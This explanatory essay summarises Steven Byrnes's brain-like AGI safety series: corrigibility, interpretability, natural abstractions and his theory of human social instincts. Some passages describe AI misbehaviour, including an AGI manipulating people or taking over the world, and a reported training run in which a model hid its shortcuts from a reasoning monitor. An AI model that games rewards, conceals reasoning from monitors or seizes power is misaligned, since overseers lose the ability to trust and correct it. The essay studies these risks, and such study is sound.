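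Eliezer Yudkowsky is strongly pessimistic because he thinks corrigibility is incompatible with the consequentialist preferences he expects powerful AGIs to have. Byrnes disagrees, repeating that an AGI could have other preferences too, including one for being helpful. He also disagrees with Christiano, arguing that some errors would damage the process that is supposed to correct them. For example, the AGI might become less inclined to check its own behaviour, or its idea of what it means for people to want something might drift. In the second case, it would use the distorted idea to work out whether people would approve of its preferences. Until the January 2026 revision, Byrnes wrote only that he wasn't convinced such drift would correct itself. He now writes that he doesn't think it would. Overall, he is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

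A more recent critique is that the AGI needs a decent starting point and at least some desire to defer to human feedback for its own sake. Suppose people ask an AGI for a plan to align a superintelligence, and it only wants them to be pleased with the answer in the short term. It will try to convince them that the plan is right, whether or not it is. People can be convinced by a bad plan: alignment experts often disagree, so some of them must already believe in plans that won't work. If the AGI instead wants people to be pleased in the long term, it has a reason to take over the world to make sure they are.

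This is compatible with a basin, but a much narrower one than Christiano describes. Designers would still have to get the AGI into it and would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

### Could people read the AGI's mind?

Interpretability tools might let designers check what the AGI wants. In his January 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes added a warning for people who expect these tools to solve the problem, and gave four reasons:

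- People may never understand some entries in the world-model. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that nobody can easily describe.
- Even if people could understand any one entry with careful study, there would be millions of them.
- The AGI would keep learning, so people might have to keep pausing it to study it again.
- If they kept pausing it, a more careless company could overtake them by letting its AGI run at full speed.

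Byrnes still supports interpretability research as part of a larger plan. In *The technical alignment problem*, he describes the Thought Assessors as a kind of interpretability system whose readings can feed into the reward.

Using such readings as a reward carries its own risk, which has already shown up in a language model. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer words associated with cheating over the course of training, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention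 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

This was a small run, separate from the training of any model that Google released. It supports Byrnes's decision to keep the monitoring assessors out of the reward, since penalising what a monitor detects can make the monitor less useful. It is weaker evidence about rewards based on the safety assessors, because a language model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it. In Byrnes's design, the assessors score the thought that leads to the action, so an AGI couldn't hide a plan just by not writing it down. But it might come to think about deception in a form that the honesty assessor doesn't recognise, and the reward would then favour such thoughts.

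### Could anyone prove what the AGI wants?

Ideally, designers could prove that an AGI was motivated to be honest. They would first have to prove which parts of its world-model represent honesty, but the world-model is huge, unlabeled and constantly changing. Byrnes thinks this probably can't be done. He still gives the problem five stars, because a solution would let people be completely confident about what an AGI was trying to do. He outlines two possible approaches.

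One approach is to define the physical objects in the world precisely, build an unambiguous language from those definitions, and translate the AGI's understanding into it. Byrnes objects that honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and even daytime are hard to describe in terms of objects with a location in space. A reader who favours this approach replied that solar cells, at least, are manageable, because their efficiency could be defined by how much power a given panel would produce in standard sunlight. The reader conceded that people might never manage to define honesty precisely.

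Byrnes had tentatively attributed this approach to John Wentworth, who corrected him in the comments. Wentworth does want an unambiguous language for proving things about an AGI's goals, but his concepts don't have to be objects in one place. He looks for "natural abstractions", which summarise information repeated in many parts of the world. For example, if it is bright outside someone's house, it is probably bright outside their office too, and "daytime" describes what the two places have in common. He added that if corrigibility turned out to be a natural abstraction, designers might not need to define many other concepts precisely.

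Byrnes answered that an AGI would invent new concepts and make plans that change the world. To judge such a plan, it would have to recognise something like corrigibility in any future the plan might produce, and he was mildly sceptical that anyone could define it well enough for that. Wentworth expected people to be able to understand the new concepts, just as someone who grew up in a desert could understand snow, so he thought it should be fairly straightforward to model how people would value them.

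Byrnes tested this by imagining that he had never heard of a digital copy of a human mind and had to decide whether to care about one. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice when he instinctively cared. An AGI could do the same if it had humanlike drives, but building one like that is the other route to safety. Wentworth thought the AGI would only need to model how people reach their values, without sharing their drives. Byrnes suspected that a good enough model would amount to a humanlike AGI inside another AGI. The outer AGI would be redundant if the inner one could be trusted, and might not notice if it couldn't. They still disagreed about whether the source of human values can be separated from the rest of human thought. Wentworth thought it can, but without much confidence.

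The other approach is to match the entries in a large, human-readable world-model to those in the AGI's world-model. One candidate is Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts. Byrnes expects the match to be fuzzy, with gaps on both sides, and can't see how it would lead to a rigorous proof. He takes some hope from programs that learn to translate between languages without examples of translated text. If parts of two world-models have the same internal structure, they may well describe the same things.

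Byrnes gives three stars to building a readable, open-source world-model, which could also help people interpret an AGI without proving anything. He rates it lower because he thinks there may be a 50% chance that future programmers wouldn't use even an excellent world-model, or would find it only slightly better than a mediocre one.

### Byrnes's verdict

Solving all these problems separately might not be enough, because the choices affect each other. Designers also need much better plans for the AGI's training data and environment, and for testing it in a sandbox. Byrnes gives five stars to "solving the whole problem", by which he means fitting everything into one plausible plan and finding out what is missing.

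Byrnes has published a simple plan, which he calls "mediocre". It uses labelled examples to make an AGI want something like human flourishing, and then lets the AGI apply that concept however it will. He thinks the plan might turn out all right, though he goes back and forth and is mildly sceptical. He is cautiously optimistic that such an AGI wouldn't torture people on a large scale. It might wipe out humanity or create a wonderful future, and he doesn't know how to find out which is more likely.

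Byrnes wants a plan that people have strong reasons to trust before they try it. He is "pretty stumped" about how to find one by this route, and is open to the possibility that nobody will. He notes that Armstrong and Wentworth are more optimistic about the parts they work on, and he hopes they are right. Meanwhile, he puts much of his own effort into giving AGIs human social instincts, which seems to him "somewhat less doomed".

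## Could an AGI be given human social instincts?

On the social-instinct route, designers would let the AGI form its own goals, much as people do. They would work out which innate drives lead people to be compassionate and moral, write similar drives into the AGI, and give it suitable experience. In Post 12, Byrnes sums this up in a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

suitable innate social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

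The designers wouldn't know exactly what the AGI wanted. They would trust it because they understood the process that produced its wants.

Byrnes thinks this route is more feasible because people sometimes turn out kind, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This argument depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" human-like, since human drives have also produced tyrants.

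### How could a fixed circuit recognise another person?

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes explains the main scientific obstacle, which he calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose Rita says something about politics that implies her colleague is stupid, and he feels hurt. Byrnes thinks a hard-wired circuit in the colleague's Steering Subsystem produces this reaction. But the colleague's ideas of Rita, politics and insults are unlabelled entries in a world-model he has learned during his life. The genome can't wire those entries to the circuit, because they didn't exist when he was born. A learning algorithm could find the connection, but only with some signal to correct its mistakes. Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution, in which case his theory of the brain is wrong.

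The drive in this example is the desire to feel liked or admired. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* argues that this desire is innate, because young children crave admiration even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults would rather hear that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help them more. Byrnes also thinks the drive exists in every culture but is almost absent in some psychopaths. He expects an innate drive to vary between people in this way, as sensitivity to pain does, but not a learned trick that works for everyone, like scratching an itch with fingernails.

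Goslings may solve a simpler version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on something that looks roughly like a mother, even a boot, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude image detector in the brainstem trains a Thought Assessor during those hours to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, leaving an assessor that recognises one particular mother. Its output goes to a hard-wired circuit that rewards the gosling for staying close. Byrnes finds this plausible but hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

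A reader objected that the assessor would become less accurate as the gosling's concepts changed. Byrnes agreed that this was possible but was slightly sceptical of any direct fix, because the brain would have no independent way to check who the mother was.

Sympathy is harder to explain because the circuit must respond to what someone else feels. Byrnes's 2022 hypothesis relies on the overlap between similar thoughts. When somebody punches a man in the stomach, his brain learns to predict a cringe. If he then sees another man take a punch, some of the same concepts become active, so his Thought Assessor sends a weaker cringe signal. Byrnes now calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". The hard-wired circuits can use it as a sign that somebody else is in pain.

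The signal is fast and involuntary, and it can lead to cruelty as well as kindness. A circuit could combine it with the man's own mood, how much he likes the other person, and cues that he is looking at a human. In schadenfreude, a sign that someone else is unhappy produces pleasure. Byrnes thinks ordinary empathy occurs when the signal is strong and lasts long enough for the Steering Subsystem to adopt the feeling as the man's own. The man then has a reason to help or to look away.

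### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposed a more specific circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and released a revised preprint in May 2026. In this account, the brain first learns which of its concepts correspond to its own emotions. Innate detectors for things like faces, speech and soft touch help it apply those concepts to other people. The circuit also places each person on a scale from friend to enemy and gives more weight to people who cause more physiological arousal, such as a faster heartbeat.

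The reward r in Byrnes's account is roughly f × a × e, though he doesn't give an equation himself. Here e is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is the arousal they cause, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a friend causes an arousal of 2 and seems to be suffering, with e at −3, the reward is −6. With an enemy, the same values of a and e give a reward of +6.

Byrnes gives the resulting drives four names, depending on whether the other person's feelings are about the observer:

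| Other person | Feelings in general | Feelings about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights |

Byrnes thinks one set of circuits produces both columns, but he suspects that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, so a single f is a simplification.

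Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful AGI. It makes an agent want people to feel pleasure, and an AGI that wanted nothing else might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI care about people's preferences and take pride in following their norms.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Someone who sees that another person is pleased with them feels good and comes to want that person's approval. People then start to imagine how those they admire would judge them, and take pride in being honest or kind even when alone. Some care what a cartoon character would think of them, though trying to manipulate a fictional character would be pointless. Byrnes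 thinks this kind of pride could keep an AGI from doing whatever it takes to achieve its goals. In the comments, he said he hoped he hadn't implied that Approval Reward was definitely a great plan.

### What is the evidence?

The best evidence supports the general claim that the Steering Subsystem can produce social behaviour. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mei and colleagues on how the hypothalamus controls innate social behaviour, and a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues on a hypothalamic circuit related to loneliness. He thinks rodent research has clearly established that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control innate social reactions. It doesn't follow that human compassion depends on the circuit he proposes.

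Byrnes supports this claim partly with introspection. He feels proudest of impressing a friend at the exact moment he imagines the friend being impressed. He also argues that empathetic signals would arise automatically if the rest of his theory is right, and says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. These last two arguments aren't independent evidence for the theory, because they assume most of it.

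USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose joy was linked to their own reward, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This fits the idea that rewards shape sympathy, but a behavioural experiment can't show which brain circuit is responsible.

In the comments on *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes's essay on Sympathy Reward, a reader raised two cases that the theory doesn't easily explain. People can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier, and research cited by the reader shows that being outdone at something important can hurt more when the rival is a close friend. A friend-or-enemy setting could explain both cases if it changed from moment to moment, but a setting that flexible would be hard to test.

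A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) argued that Approval Reward could sustain a norm but not start one, and asked why people punish harmless offences such as bad fashion. Byrnes thought this was a good objection, and suggested that such social patterns first arise from non-social causes.

Researchers could test the theory by tracing the connections of particular cells in the hypothalamus, or by switching the cells on and off. This is difficult in humans because the hypothalamus is small and deep in the brain. Byrnes also blames a lack of interest. He thinks neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but almost none on what it finds rewarding. Experimenters can study learning in rats with just cheese and electric shocks, so they don't need to know what else the brain rewards.

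Byrnes gives reverse-engineering human social instincts five stars out of five for priority. He wants it done long before anyone works out how the cortex models the world, but far more research goes into the cortex. He gives three stars to checking the neuroscience in Posts 2 to 7, which no one has yet reviewed carefully. He says that if those posts are wrong, the rest of the series should be discarded too.

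### Could designers leave out the cruelty?

Designers wouldn't want to copy every human instinct. In his January 2026 revision of Post 12, Byrnes wrote that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so designers could strengthen one and weaken the other. The simplest method would be to make the AGI treat everyone as a friend by keeping f positive in the equation above. The AGI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

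However, an AGI that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because in Byrnes's theory people recognise an emotion partly by briefly simulating it. He suggests keeping spite at a very low level, or perhaps only during training. He also warns that other kind and cruel drives may be impossible to separate. One reader suspected that this was true even of the friend and enemy halves of Byrnes's circuit, and that a system would resist attempts to separate them more as it became more capable.

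Alternatively, the AGI could learn about human emotions by watching people, and programmers could then find and label those concepts in its world-model. Byrnes leans towards this method, but it also has the controlled route's problem of drifting concepts. Programmers could keep training the AGI's reactions on new labels, but the AGI may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. Byrnes is inclined to keep updating the reactions, because human values already develop this way.

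### Why "humans are like this" is not enough

If an AGI were like a human in every respect, designers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it would probably have no human body or childhood, and it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold. Researchers are also unlikely to copy the instincts perfectly. Byrnes thinks a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. Designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and he says no such theory exists yet.

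The theory would have to explain whom the AGI cares about. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The balance between its drives matters too. If Sympathy Reward is too strong, the AGI might gradually change society's norms until they allow it to put everyone on the drips. If it is too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes thinks there must be a workable range in between, but he doesn't know where it is.

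The difference in power between an AGI and a human may be the hardest to allow for. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would detect, so this fear wouldn't stop it. But he also notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, while he can happily annoy people if he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he is honest mainly out of pride. That motive might survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of design. This is weak evidence, because nobody has ever had as much power as such an AGI would have.

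Designers would also need to influence what the AGI takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways people develop pride in something. Someone may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first way for an AGI, because seeming honest wins approval just as well as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He prefers the second way, in which an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to take pride in finding the truth and explaining it clearly.

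Byrnes's current favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and ask it how to protect the world from rogue superintelligence. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem even worse. He admits that the plan amounts to copying part of his own temperament, and that nobody would have invented such a convoluted mechanism without the human example.

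Even a successful design might not stay in use. Byrnes expects competition to push developers from generous AGIs towards selfish, ruthless ones. Developers of controlled AGIs would face similar pressure, because caution and human supervision slow those AGIs down.

### Why not raise it in a loving family?

People new to AI safety often suggest raising an AGI in a loving family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and the animals often seriously injured someone. A loving home helps a child become kind because the child has innate drives that respond to love. Yudkowsky similarly argued in his essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* that programmers would have to design the AI's response to good parents, and that it would be easier to make the AI kind regardless of its parents.

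The effects of a good upbringing could also fade. A brain-like AGI keeps learning, so the real world becomes part of its training, and programmers can't control that part. In a subsection he added in January 2026, Byrnes compares the AGI to a child who behaves as their parents wish at home, then moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit them better. As a starting point, he would mostly ignore the AGI's childhood and focus on its innate drives and the world it will live in.

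Byrnes still thinks childhood matters. People from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do great harm. An AGI might also take irreversible actions before later experience changed its values, or edit its own code to make its childhood desires permanent.

Jilk and colleagues made a more careful proposal in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They would first reverse-engineer human social instincts and install them in the AGI, then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes agrees that the instincts come first, and thinks raising the AGI in a family would probably work. But he doubts that this is necessary or practical, because the AGI might learn much faster than people can talk to it.

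He bases this on a rough estimate. A chip can switch every 0.5 nanoseconds, while most operations in a neuron are accurate to perhaps 5 milliseconds, which makes chips about 10,000,000 times faster. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, the AGI would learn 1,000 times faster than a person:

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

If an AGI learned about 1,000 times faster than a human, it could get twenty years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation (an invented figure), the conversations would take about 208 days without a break, almost thirty times as long as the rest of its training. Ten copies, each talking to a different person, could finish in about 21 days if engineers could combine what the copies learned. Developers who skipped the conversations would still have a large advantage, especially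 if training took many attempts. Byrnes warns that the true speed-up could be much lower or higher.

Showing the AGI videos at high speed could reduce the delay. Byrnes believes people learn more by watching others than Western parents tend to assume. He suggests labelling which people in the videos the AGI should admire, since people tend to imitate those they admire. One reader objected that babies seem to learn much better from interaction.

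In the later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that videos can lead to Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, so the AGI would also have to talk to people who can judge it. If Approval Reward is what keeps sympathy from becoming ruthless, developers would need to include some live contact.

### Which route should researchers take?

Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both routes, because nobody yet knows which is feasible or which would have better results. Designers could also combine them, either by using interpretability and other methods from the controlled route to debug an AGI with social instincts, or by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts in case it meets a situation they didn't foresee.

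Wentworth suggested in their earlier exchange that an AGI could model human values without having human drives, which would avoid the choice. He worried that an AI relying on human-like reasoning for everything else would do something catastrophically stupid. In his example of the fusion power plant, people know what they value but don't think to ask the right question. An AGI that can design machines beyond human understanding must also be better than humans at noticing such problems.

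Byrnes replied that any AI could overlook something, because none will be omniscient. But he said some people are much better than others at avoiding wishful thinking and laziness, and still have fairly normal moral feelings. He was optimistic that an AGI with social instincts could be unusually good at avoiding them. He also doubted that designers could separate the two kinds of reasoning, because people use the same mental abilities to decide what they care about and to understand a confusing topic.

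*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to be human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Designers would then not have to reproduce human psychology, but they would still need to know how the AI will behave when it has a real chance to seize power. The essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a way to go rogue that doesn't conflict with its other values.
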